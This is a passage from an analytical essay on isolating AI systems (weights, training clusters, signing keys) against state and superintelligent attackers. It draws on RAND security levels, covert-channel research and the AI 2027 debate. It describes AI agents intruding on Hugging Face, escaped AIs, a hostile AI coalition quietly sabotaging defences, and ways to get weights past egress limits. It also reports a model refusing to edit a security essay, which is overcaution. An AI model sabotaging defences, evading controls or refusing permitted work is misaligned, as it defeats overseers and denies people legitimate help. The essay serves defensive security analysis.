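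An owner who inspects only the source code of imported software would miss a trick like this. A proof about the finished machine instructions, like the one for xv6, could expose it if the specification rules out secret passwords, but most imported software has no such proof. An AI system also needs drivers for its chips, the program that serves the model, and the weights, which may already contain unwanted behaviour from poisoned training data.

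Insiders can carry an attack across an air gap themselves. In a few of the 17 cases ESET studied, the malware didn't use a connected computer, and everything indicated that someone on site prepared the drive, ran the program and carried the data away. An air gap does little to stop someone who has access to both the weights and a USB port. Guards may search for drives, but a one-terabyte drive can be smaller than a thumb and easily hidden.

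### Connections that nobody counted

Many networks that people call air-gapped are not. In 2026 the security company Sygnia described a spying campaign it named Operation Highland, in which a group linked to China had kept access to a supposedly isolated network for almost ten years. The network belonged to a large organisation, which Sygnia did not name. According to Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau*, the network had no direct connection to the internet, but internet-facing servers could reach some of the organisation's internal servers, which could in turn reach the isolated network.

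The attackers took over a server at the outer end and changed the settings of a second server inside, so that an ordinary-looking web request from outside made the second server open a connection into the isolated network. They also replaced the programs that check passwords with altered versions, some of which recorded each password as an administrator typed it. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026), a summary by Thailand's government computer emergency team, likewise describes internet-connected machines as stepping stones.

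This network never had an air gap as defined here. The case shows that an organisation can wrongly believe for a decade that it has an air gap, but not that attackers can cross a real one remotely. OpenAI made a smaller mistake of this type when it allowed one route out of the test environment from which its models attacked Hugging Face.

The partial isolation also slowed the clean-up. SecurityBrief UK reported that most of the affected machines couldn't download clean software and that they ran many different versions of Linux. Sygnia therefore had to match replacement parts to each machine and rehearse the repair in a laboratory. The attackers needed years of patience and a lot of expertise, and Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, expects AI to reduce the need for both.

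An owner can look for forgotten connections by tracing every cable, removing wireless hardware, and listing every machine that can send anything to the protected ones. This is manageable for a few computers in one room. It is harder for a data centre with thousands of machines, plus remote power controls and cooling systems that suppliers maintain over the network, because someone has to repeat the search after every change.

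### Signals by sound, light, heat and radio

A computer without a network connection still makes noise, gives off heat and radio waves, and has blinking lights. Malware can use any of these as a covert channel, a way to pass information through something never meant to carry it. It might run a fan faster for a 1 and slower for a 0, while a phone in the same room records the sound and turns it back into data.

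Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built many such channels. These are some of their results, with the time each channel would need to send a 256-bit encryption key or one terabyte of model weights:

| What carries the signal | Speed | Range | Key | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | 8 m | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
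| Radio waves from a disk cable | 1 bit a second | about 1 m | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| Radio waves from memory chips | 1,000 bits a second | about 3 m | a quarter of a second | 250 years |
| Disk activity light | 4,000 bits a second | in view of the light | less than a tenth of a second | 63 years |

In all of these experiments, the malware was already on the isolated computer. An attacker must therefore first cross the gap by another route, and also needs a receiver nearby, such as an infected phone or a camera with a view of the machine. ESET found no case of attackers using such a channel, and urged defenders to deal with USB drives first. That advice is sensible against today's spies, who find USB drives easier to use. If the owner has removed the USB ports, an attacker has more reason to try the harder methods.

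Some leaks don't need malware. Hindustan Times recounts that in 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed an instrument across the laboratory jump each time a military cipher machine scrambled a letter. The machine's switches gave off a burst of radio energy that differed from letter to letter. Bell's engineers then listened to a working army cipher centre from across the street, about 80 feet away, and within a few hours had recovered roughly three quarters of its messages. The standard for secret rooms grew out of this discovery. An attacker can still sometimes learn an encryption key from the power a modern chip draws or the radio waves it gives off.

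### What a slow channel protects

The times in the table come from dividing the amount of data by the speed. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 1,000 bits a second

```
key:      256 / 1,000          = 0.256 seconds
weights:  8 × 10^12 / 1,000    = 8 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 250 years
```

An air gap that leaks only slowly therefore protects large files well but short secrets badly. If an owner encrypts the weights and stores a backup somewhere less secure, a thief who copies the backup needs only the key, which could leak in a quarter of a second. The owner can avoid this by keeping the backup behind an air gap too, or by keeping the key in a chip that uses it without letting programs read it.

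The same reasoning applies to discs and drives. Schneier recommended carrying files on the smallest storage device available and filling any spare room, so that malware has no space to hide stolen data. He mentioned miniature CDs that hold 30 megabytes. Moving a terabyte would take about 33,000 of them, or 91 years at one disc a day. But a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so each disc could hold more than 900,000 keys.

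An attacker who wants to alter or destroy an AI system may not need to get any data out, as Stuxnet showed. Not much has to go in either, because an exploit can fit in a few thousand bytes. Any limit on transfer speed or storage that lets useful files through would also let through an exploit that small, so the owner has to rely on inspecting what comes in.

The 250 years are also not a limit set by physics. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest speed at which a noisy channel can carry data without errors:

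```
C = B × log2(1 + S/N)
```

Here *C* is the speed in bits a second, *B* is the range of frequencies the signal uses, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal compared with the noise. Suppose malware can make a computer send on a band one million hertz wide, and the signal is a tenth as strong as the noise at the receiver. The formula then allows about 137,500 bits a second, so sending a terabyte would take less than two years. A thousand machines sending at once, each on its own band, could send it in under a day. These numbers are invented, and nobody has built such a channel, but a superintelligence might come closer to the limit than Guri's team did.

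Shielding helps because it lowers *S*. If metal walls cut the power of this signal to a millionth, the limit falls to about 0.14 bits a second. At that rate, one machine would need nearly two million years to send the terabyte, and a thousand machines would need almost two thousand, but one machine could send the key in half an hour. Once a signal is much weaker than the noise, each further tenfold cut in its power makes the channel roughly ten times slower, however clever the sender is. Good shielding can therefore keep even a superintelligence from taking the weights by radio, but the owner should assume that a key could leak if malware has reached it and a receiver is close enough.

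### The routes a superintelligence could widen

Persuasion is probably the first thing a superintelligence would do better than any past attacker. It can't send a message to the isolated computer, but it can write to the people who work there, study their debts and quarrels, and pretend to be a colleague or a friend. If 50 people can each carry files across the gap, and the attacker has a 2% chance of winning over each of them, it has a 64% chance of winning over at least one. If only 10 people have access, the chance falls to 18%. If the owner also requires two people to approve and watch each transfer, the attacker must win over at least two of the ten, and the chance falls to 1.6%.

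That calculation assumes that each person resists independently, and the 2% is a guess. An attacker that finds one argument or threat that works on everyone would make the second person much less useful. It could also trick both people into approving a file that looks legitimate, without corrupting either of them. Still, an owner can reduce the number of people with access and the number of transfers without outwitting anyone.

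Another promising route is to hide flaws in software that other people will import. Thompson's secret password would have been obvious to anyone who read the machine instructions carefully enough. Large programs depend on thousands of packages, and a superintelligence could instead add an ordinary-looking mistake to one of them, such as a missing length check that matters only in rare circumstances. Anyone who noticed it would probably take it for an honest error. The owner's own AI could look for such flaws before each import, but a weaker model may miss what a stronger one has hidden.

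A stronger attacker would also need less feedback. GoldenJackal's malware had to report back and wait for the next program because it couldn't choose its own next step. A small AI model carried in on a drive could explore an isolated network on its own. If the isolated system is itself an AI system, it also has powerful chips and a capable model that an intruder could misuse. A capable language model doesn't fit on a 30-megabyte disc, so small storage devices help the defender, but instructions for misusing a model already inside would fit easily.

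Even a superintelligent attacker needs a physical route into the machine. It has none if nobody brings anything in, no radio or network hardware is present, and no one outside can influence the people with access. An owner can come close to these conditions by importing only software that existed before any attacker could have tampered with it, and by keeping all later files out. The software would still contain its original bugs, but an outside attacker couldn't send the input that triggers them.

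## Isolating an AI system and what it costs

The owner of an AI system can rarely keep all new files out. Researchers want to improve the model, and users want to send it questions and read the answers. The owner therefore has to decide which parts to isolate and how strictly, depending on the attacker.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* grades the protection of weights by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. RAND defined five levels and listed the measures each would need at a minimum, including those of all lower levels:

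| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, ordinary commercial security products |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No more than 20 people able to copy the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Weights in a physically separate set-up, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
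| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent only if it should hold after every other layer has failed.

The separate set-up at level 4 can be one machine or a whole data centre. Staff remove its cameras, speakers and wireless hardware and fill the USB ports with glue. At level 5, nobody enters without supervision, and staff may not plug in an outside device even to repair a serious fault in the service that customers use. RAND did not require complete isolation for the copies of the weights used to serve customers. It wrote that companies would need new hardware before they could serve customers at this level.

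In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This strongly supports isolation, but the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

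Level 5, the top of the scale, is defined by human attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at this level as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Even the most capable states can't do this often, because they have few such experts. A superintelligence that could run thousands of copies of itself wouldn't have this shortage, so level 5 is probably the least protection an owner would need against it.

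### Where the leading companies stand

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centre security, the speaker said that AI companies sometimes still stored model weights on researchers' laptops. RAND's level 2 already rules this out.

By late 2026, the companies had moved up the scale. On December 4, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that neither company fully met level 3, and that stopping a state such as China would take a much higher level. The Financial Times had no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

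Anthropic replied that protection against states needed more investment and cooperation with the government. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI said it used several layers of defence, including AI tools.

Anthropic had already begun to isolate its most sensitive models in restricted groups of computers, for both training and everyday use. It was also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helped to write. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered that number typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. (An issue is not necessarily something an attacker could use.)

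Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

### A draft standard for level 5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The security chiefs or deputy chiefs of OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the group's work, as did a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. The first version of the draft, from March 2026, deals mainly with things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

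The draft describes two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is a network for research and training with no connection to any outside network. It can join several buildings, but every link between them must pass through two encryption devices from different makers, in case one is flawed. The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, the only places where machines may work directly with the weights. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped, though each has a narrow link to the outer zone, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

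Isolation would make researchers' work slower and less convenient. They would work in rooms without phones, cameras or wireless devices, on computers that can't open a web page. Two enclaves could not exchange large files over a network, so staff would have to carry encrypted drives between them. Companies that train one model in several data centres depend on constant exchanges between the sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could instead carry updates between the sites once a day, but they accept that training this way may turn out to be impossible.

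Data from outside would wait in a separate area until software and people had checked it for attacks. Training data is hard to check this way because there is so much of it. RAND cited a rumour that GPT-4 was trained on more than 10 terabytes. At 250 words a minute, or about 1,500 bytes, one person would need some 12,700 years of nonstop reading to get through 10 terabytes. People could check only samples, and the draft concedes that no existing software reliably detects attacks by a sophisticated opponent.

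A private company may also be unable to vet its employees well enough. Governments can investigate people in ways that companies can't, and the draft leaves open whether level 5 is possible without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

In July, the US standards agency NIST (2026) held a workshop that included talks on the draft and on a RAND standard for level 3. In August, it published its own draft analysis of threats to AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. So far, this work has produced drafts and plans, and no company has announced that it has reached level 5.

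Isolating the weights doesn't protect the know-how behind them. According to RAND's later study, that know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The draft's outer zone would protect only the code and documents.

### AI that already runs offline

An AI model can answer questions without an internet connection if its operator has the weights, the software and suitable chips. In 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run Gemini models in a customer's own data centre.

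Such installations mainly protect the customer's documents. A spy agency can ask the model about secret files without sending them to the company that made it. Each installation also gives the maker another copy of the weights to protect, in a building that someone else controls. Classified networks at least already have strict rules. The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from one set of these rules, the US Defense Department's standard for clouds that hold secret information, and adds requirements for AI.

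Users of an isolated model lose access to current information. If an analyst had asked one about PHP2Shell on the day the fix came out, the model would have had no information about it unless somebody had carried in the news. The model also can't search the web, call an outside database or test a program on a remote service. The customer can copy some of these tools into the closed network, but a copied database starts going out of date immediately.

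Updates arrive late as well, because staff have to inspect each one and carry it in. A few months make a large difference in security work, as the jump in OpenAI's Linux results between July and October 2026 showed. A closed network that replaced its model once a year could spend most of that year relying on one well behind its attackers' models.

These losses are acceptable for many jobs. An analyst summarising old reports doesn't need web search, and neither does an engineer checking a design against fixed rules. Offline AI is therefore practical when a known group of people works with a known body of material.

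### Systems that have to stay connected

A public assistant has to receive messages from millions of strangers. An AI that protects other networks has to read their traffic and act before an intruder does. Disconnecting either one makes it safe from remote attackers but stops it from doing its job, which is the central objection to the air gap as a general answer. Shutting down a hospital's defensive AI to keep it safe also helps attackers by removing one of the hospital's defenses.

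Thiergart and colleagues avoid the objection by designing for a company whose AI does most of the company's research. They expect such a company to earn more from that research than from selling access to the model, so it could keep its best model for internal use and offer the public a weaker one. The public would then lose the best model's help, including help with finding and repairing flaws.

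The objection is weaker for individual parts of a system. Users never need access to a model's weights, only its answers. The team that trains the next model needs no connection to the public, and the machine that approves software updates may be needed for only a few minutes a week. An owner can strictly isolate these parts while keeping the public service online.

### Between connected and isolated

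One partial measure is a one-way link, often called a data diode. The link is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no signal can travel back, whatever software the attacker controls. RAND recommends such links at level 4 for the records of who used the weights. The machines send each record to a separate, isolated network, so an intruder who takes over the machines can't erase the records already sent.

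A one-way link into an isolated model can deliver news and documents without letting stolen data out. The sender gets no confirmation, so it usually has to send everything more than once. The link also doesn't filter what it delivers, so a prompt injection hidden in a document would reach the model. A question-and-answer service needs traffic in both directions, and two one-way links in opposite directions would form an ordinary two-way connection.

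Such a service can have a narrow interface instead. At level 4, every message to or from the protected machines would pass through special hardware that can't run programs sent to it. The hardware would accept little besides requests for answers. The attack surface would be tiny, and the code would be small enough for programmers to prove it correct, as they did with seL4. But the requests would still be free text that the model has to read.

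The chips can also keep the weights from the rest of the machine. In confidential computing, data stays encrypted until it is inside a protected area of the chip, so an intruder who controls the operating system sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depended on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers did not promise that their chips would resist physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to get data out. Chip makers need years to add new protections, so the draft urges AI companies to ask for them early.

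Signing keys need very little contact with anything. A signing key is a secret number that the owner uses to mark software or weights as approved, and machines can refuse anything without a valid mark. The owner can keep the key on a computer that never joins a network:

1. A connected computer calculates a fingerprint of the new file, a number of perhaps 32 bytes that would change if anyone altered the file.
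2. Staff carry the fingerprint to the isolated computer, which uses the key to turn it into a signature.
3. They carry the signature back and attach it to the file.

The isolated computer never opens the file, so a malicious file can't infect it, but it also can't check the contents before signing. If an attacker swaps the file before step 1, the staff will sign the attacker's version, and every machine will accept it as genuine. Two people should therefore calculate the fingerprint on separate computers and compare the results.

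An air gap around the signing key doesn't help if an attacker can forge signatures without it. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. Many signature systems depend on the same kinds of mathematical problem as encryption, so an owner who keeps a key for years should plan to replace the signature system as well as the key.

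ProtoThema mentions a related worry that spies may record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they can. This is a reason to move weights between buildings on guarded drives rather than over network links, even with strong encryption.

Offline backups protect against destruction. A terabyte fits on one drive, which can sit unplugged in a safe while an attacker deletes everything on the network. But a backup may contain the attacker's changes. If someone altered the weights in March and the owner noticed in June, every copy made in between would be suspect. The owner also needs older copies and a record of each copy's fingerprint. RAND suggests a similar practice for software at level 3, where staff regularly compare the running programs with a protected master copy.

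Keeping the weights secret can make them harder to recover. RAND's level 5 forbids any spare way to retrieve the keys that decrypt the weights, since a thief could use it too. If the owner loses those keys, they can't decrypt their own backup.

### A limit of one gigabyte a day

A limit on outgoing data relies on the difference in size between a model and its answers. Suppose that the weights fill one terabyte, and that the cable out of the protected room can carry only one gigabyte a day, or about 93,000 bits a second:

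```
1 terabyte / (1 gigabyte per day) = 1,000 days
```

The attacker can't speed up the copying with clever software, because the hardware limits the transfer rate. RAND suggests a stricter limit for level 4. The protected system would be allowed to send out perhaps 5% of the weights' size a year, so copying all of them would take 20 years.

After 1,000 days, the stolen model would also be old. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, so a Chinese thief would probably have a better model of their own by then. But the wait alone would not stop every attacker, since the spies in Operation Highland kept their access for almost ten years.

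A thief may not need all of the terabyte. Companies often store each number in a model less precisely to save memory. If the thief cut each number from 16 bits to 4, the copy would lose some quality, but it would be a quarter of the size and take 250 days to send out. An intruder who controlled the chips might even train a smaller imitation inside the protected room. A 10-gigabyte imitation could be sent out in ten days. The owner should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

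Answers to legitimate users leave through the same cable. A 300-word answer takes about 2,000 bytes, so one gigabyte a day is enough for 500,000 answers, which would suit a research group. But a public service that gives 100 million people five answers a day would send out a terabyte daily, as much data as the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues say their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

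Dividing the service among 1,000 rooms, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, would not fix this. An attacker who controlled all the rooms could take a different thousandth of the weights from each and have a full copy in a day. Customers would notice if they received weights instead of answers, so the attacker would have to hide the theft in a small part of the traffic. If the stolen data made up 1% of the traffic, copying the weights would take 100 days. The owner would have that long to notice the theft, but FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods used in ordinary offices may not cope with the amount of data in an AI data centre.

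RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Based on the arithmetic, the answer seems to depend on the system, since a limit interferes little with the use of a laboratory's internal model but is nearly useless for a mass service.

A limit on outgoing data doesn't prevent misuse of the running model. An intruder with an employee's password could ask the model to write exploits, and a limit of one gigabyte per day would still let out 100,000 exploits of 10,000 bytes each. The limit also doesn't apply to incoming data, so it can't stop someone from changing the weights or planting instructions. To make misuse harder, the owner needs to set limits on each account, record what people ask, and require a second person to approve dangerous requests.

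Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, they send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that, in September 2026, American security agencies said six companies based in China had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. A company can block suspicious accounts, but an attacker who looks like a customer will still get answers.

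### Matching the isolation to each part

An owner who treats the parts of an AI system separately might arrange them like this:

| Asset | Connection it needs | Suitable isolation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | None, except when staff copy them to the machines that use them | Air gap, very few people with access, encrypted drives for transfers | Corrupt or deceived staff, tampered hardware |
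| Training cluster | Data and code coming in, results and finished weights going out | No outside network, checks on everything that enters, a hardware limit on outgoing data | Poisoned data, hidden flaws in imported software, know-how that leaves with employees |
| Signing keys | Fingerprints in, signatures out | A separate offline computer, with two people present | Staff approve a harmful file, or an attacker learns to forge signatures |
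| Public service | Constant traffic with users in both directions | A narrow interface, weights encrypted outside the chip, limits on accounts and on the model's tools | Prompt injection, stolen accounts, distillation, theft through an unknown flaw |
| Backups | None, except during copying and testing | Unplugged drives in guarded places, with the decryption keys stored elsewhere | A stolen drive, a lost key, copies that already contain an attacker's changes |

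## Whether a well-intentioned AI could hold out against a stronger attacker

A public AI service has to stay connected, so its owner can't rely on isolation alone. The third premise of the case for the air gap is that a defender can't make up for a stronger attacker's advantage, even with AI help. Nobody can test this on a real superintelligence yet, and people disagree about it partly because some are thinking about defending one computer system and others about defending the whole world.

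### Why good AIs might lose

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2022) expected that powerful, well-behaved AIs would often fail to stop AIs that had escaped human control. Byrnes reasoned that attacking may be easier than defending, that people may not trust their good AIs enough to let them act, and that the good AIs may lack resources. Byrnes also doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem.

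Byrnes was asking about the whole world, including its nuclear weapons. Some of these handicaps matter less to an owner protecting only one system.

One handicap for a defending AI is the law. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) examines this problem. An attacking AI can spread to any server it can hack, pay helpers with stolen money and manipulate people. A defending AI works for people or companies that have to obey the law, and a private security company can legally do little outside its clients' machines. A police AI could do more, but only after someone broke a law and only within its own country. In return, the defender may have open access to money and staff, public trust and help from the authorities.

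The law mostly limits how a defender can pursue an attacker. Owners may rewrite, monitor or switch off their own machines, so the law does little to hinder a defender that acts only on those machines. But the attacker remains free to try again.

For a single system, owners' caution about letting an AI act is a bigger problem. Hugging Face's AI detected the intrusion in July 2026, but the intruding agents kept their access for about two and a half days. An AI with permission to disconnect machines could have done so within seconds.

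That permission is also risky. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) warns that an attacker could trick a defending AI into disabling healthy machines. The attacker could rehearse the trick billions of times on a similar model, and more capable models have so far tended to offer more ways to deceive them.

An owner can reduce this risk by letting the AI take only steps that are easy to undo on its own. It might disconnect a server without asking, but need a person's approval to wipe one. An attacker who fooled it could then interrupt the service but not destroy the data.

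### Why the defender might hold

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. In its darker ending, the leading AIs gain control of the world and kill nearly everyone. Buterin responded in July with an essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin's main complaint was that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged.

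Buterin expected computer security to favour defenders strongly in the long run. As long as only attackers had a superintelligent bug finder, they would find many flaws. Once such tools were widely available, developers would run them on every new version and fix the flaws before release.

He expected some flaws to survive because human intentions are complicated and companies would rather add features to unimportant software than perfect it. But he thought neither reason applied to the systems that keep people alive, where the question is simply whether an attacker can gain root access.

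Part of Buterin's evidence is weak. He projected a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, using figures gathered by an AI research tool. Those figures assumed top-quality security techniques, which most software doesn't use.

*AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin also argued that if they couldn't write code without such flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. This is a good reason to think that a superintelligence could write secure code, but it doesn't show that the defender would have one. In the scenario, the 100 million copies are on the attacker's side.

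### What a perfect attacker could do

Even an attacker who finds every flaw can't use one that isn't there. Suppose that an attacker can reach *k* flaws in a system, and that the owner has a 90% chance of repairing each one before the attack. A perfect attacker gets in unless the owner has repaired all of them, so the owner's chance of holding out is

```
0.9^k
```

Now suppose instead that the attacker is only as good as the owner and also finds each flaw with a probability of 90%, searching independently. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the owner misses it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The owner then holds out with a probability of 0.91^*k*:

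| Flaws within reach | Owner holds out against an equal attacker | Owner holds out against a perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 90% |
| 5 | 62% | 59% |
| 20 | 15% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 0.003% |

In this example, the number of flaws matters far more than the attacker's superiority. Removing enough code to cut the reachable flaws from 20 to five would help the owner much more than facing an equal attacker instead of a perfect one.

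The equal attacker does this well only because the two sides miss different flaws. If both used the same model and missed the same flaws, only the perfect attacker would still be dangerous.

A weaker attacker can win if it and the defender search for ways in independently. Lohn imagines a defender who has blocked a million ways in and an attacker who knows only a thousand. If one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker can get in.

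Lohn also lists limits that apply to any intelligence. Nobody can try passwords faster than the available computing power allows, or copy data out faster than the connection can carry it. Software that meets a proved specification can't be broken directly, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Lohn thinks a very advanced AI would be more likely to get around these limits than to break them. For example, it might persuade an employee to reveal a password that would take centuries to guess. Defenders can therefore concentrate on protecting the assumptions, which is a smaller job than protecting everything.

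### What the owner has that the attacker lacks

An owner can read the source code of its own software, while attackers often can't, which still makes attacks harder for today's models. This advantage applies only to private code and ends if an intruder copies that code. A superintelligence might also need source code less than today's models do.

The owner also controls the machines. Military planners traditionally assume that an invading army needs three times as many soldiers as the defenders, who can dig trenches and build walls. Lohn suggests that the defender's advantage may be even greater on a computer network, because the defender builds the entire network. An owner can change the connections overnight, record everything that happens and shut the network down.

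An intruder has to work with less. A defender can search a gigabyte of software for flaws on a powerful computer and doesn't care who notices. An intruder who did this on the victim's machines, or sent the gigabyte elsewhere, would risk discovery. (An AI data centre is an unfortunate exception, because its chips and models are exactly what an intruder would want to borrow.)

These advantages depend on owners knowing their own systems. Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said that his people took the time to know a network better than the people who designed it or protected it. A patient attacker finds out which technologies are actually on a network, and these can differ from the ones the company meant to use. An AI that constantly checks every machine could help the owner catch up.

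A company that develops leading models has another advantage, because it can use a new model to search its own software for vulnerabilities before anyone outside has access to the model. If an attacker has the strongest AI, the attacker has this advantage instead.

### How long a lead is too long

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree on more than their exchange suggests. Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up. Kokotajlo expects this to happen, because he thinks the leading companies would merge with their rivals or drive them out of business.

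Kokotajlo feared that well-intentioned AIs would lose if they were six months behind. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the lead. But at least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of building one to set a company back by more than three months.

The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, since building physical infrastructure or carrying out a takeover takes years. That may be true of factories and air filters, but software changes faster. An owner who had fixed all 166 Linux flaws that OpenAI's July model exploited would still have faced at least 782 of the 948 that the October model exploited, though higher spending explains part of the difference.

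A three-month gap can therefore matter a great deal for a system like Linux. It would matter much less for a small program with only a few flaws, and not at all for one with none.

A head start helps defenders only if they can complete their repairs before it ends. Suppose that a new model can find a certain set of flaws, that one side gets it 30 days before the other, and that finding, fixing and installing take either 72 days or 10. (The PHP team needed 72 days just to get from the report to a release.) These are the periods in which an attacker could use the flaws:

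| Who gets the model first | Repairs take 72 days | Repairs take 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 42 days | None |
| Attacker | 102 days | 40 days |

Faster repair is worth having in both cases, but it can't fully protect a defender who gets the model second.

In practice, head starts have been short. Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview in April 2026. By May, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, had comparable abilities (Schneier on Security, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, 2026). The company Aisle also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, though a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced that it exists. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger were still unfixed in November.

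### When the defences come from the attacker

Most of the defences Buterin described would need AI to design or build them. In *AI 2027*, the most capable AIs all belong to a coalition that secretly works against people. Abram Demski, whose 2012 interview started the LessWrong exchange described earlier, pointed out that these AIs could produce a poor version of a crucial defence, or not produce it at all.

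Kokotajlo thinks they could do this without arousing suspicion by running many impressive defence projects and leaving out the few that would stop them. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of the best projects and checking whether the AI had missed an obvious one. Kokotajlo doubted that a company whose leaders already trusted the AI would act on such a warning.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, extended the argument to mathematical proofs. If people asked a hostile superintelligence for tools with proofs of safety, it could exploit errors in the proof checker or prove a theorem that they misunderstood. Using several independent checkers makes checker errors harder to exploit. Misunderstanding is more worrying, because people can misread a theorem even when no one is trying to deceive them, as happened with xv6.

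The sabotage argument holds only if the defenders have no capable AI on their side. Byrnes made a similar point in *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had argued that good people would use powerful good AIs to stop bad people's AIs. Byrnes replied that this fails if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that is good.

An owner with a well-intentioned AI can use it to inspect tools from elsewhere. But it might miss a flaw that a stronger AI had hidden, so the owner also needs to limit what those tools can access.

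### Who gets the best tools

Schneier concluded from the July intrusion that governments and companies can't control AI hacking. According to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, restricted access, export controls and research pauses are futile. Anyone can download a model such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and run it without safeguards. Attackers can also make a cheaper model much more effective with a better harness, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work. Schneier estimated that any lead American companies have is only a few months.

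Restrictions also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack. Schneier reports that Claude Fable 5 refused even to edit his essay because of its topic. He wants the US government to say clearly that it will not ban models with advanced hacking skills, so that companies stop withholding them from defenders.

Schneier is right that a restriction can't keep attackers away from these abilities forever. But "futile" is too strong, because even if the lead is a few months, as he estimates, defenders could use that time for repairs. Mathur estimates that Chinese models are further behind, by six to 12 months. A restriction helps if it delays attackers more than defenders, but it wastes the lead if it locks out a company under attack.

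Access will also be unequal among defenders. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who "us" is when people say that AI will defend us. Large institutions can afford the tools and the staff to use them, but a three-person company or a volunteer who maintains software alone can't. An AI company can afford its own defence but may run code from people who can't, so it has a practical reason to pay for theirs.

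Conffab's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) suggests that defenders can harden a system only by spending more on computing to find exploits than attackers do. This comparison leaves out an advantage for defenders. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, finding and patching a flaw denies it to every attacker forever. Defenders' spending therefore adds up over the years, while rival attackers might each have to pay for their own search.

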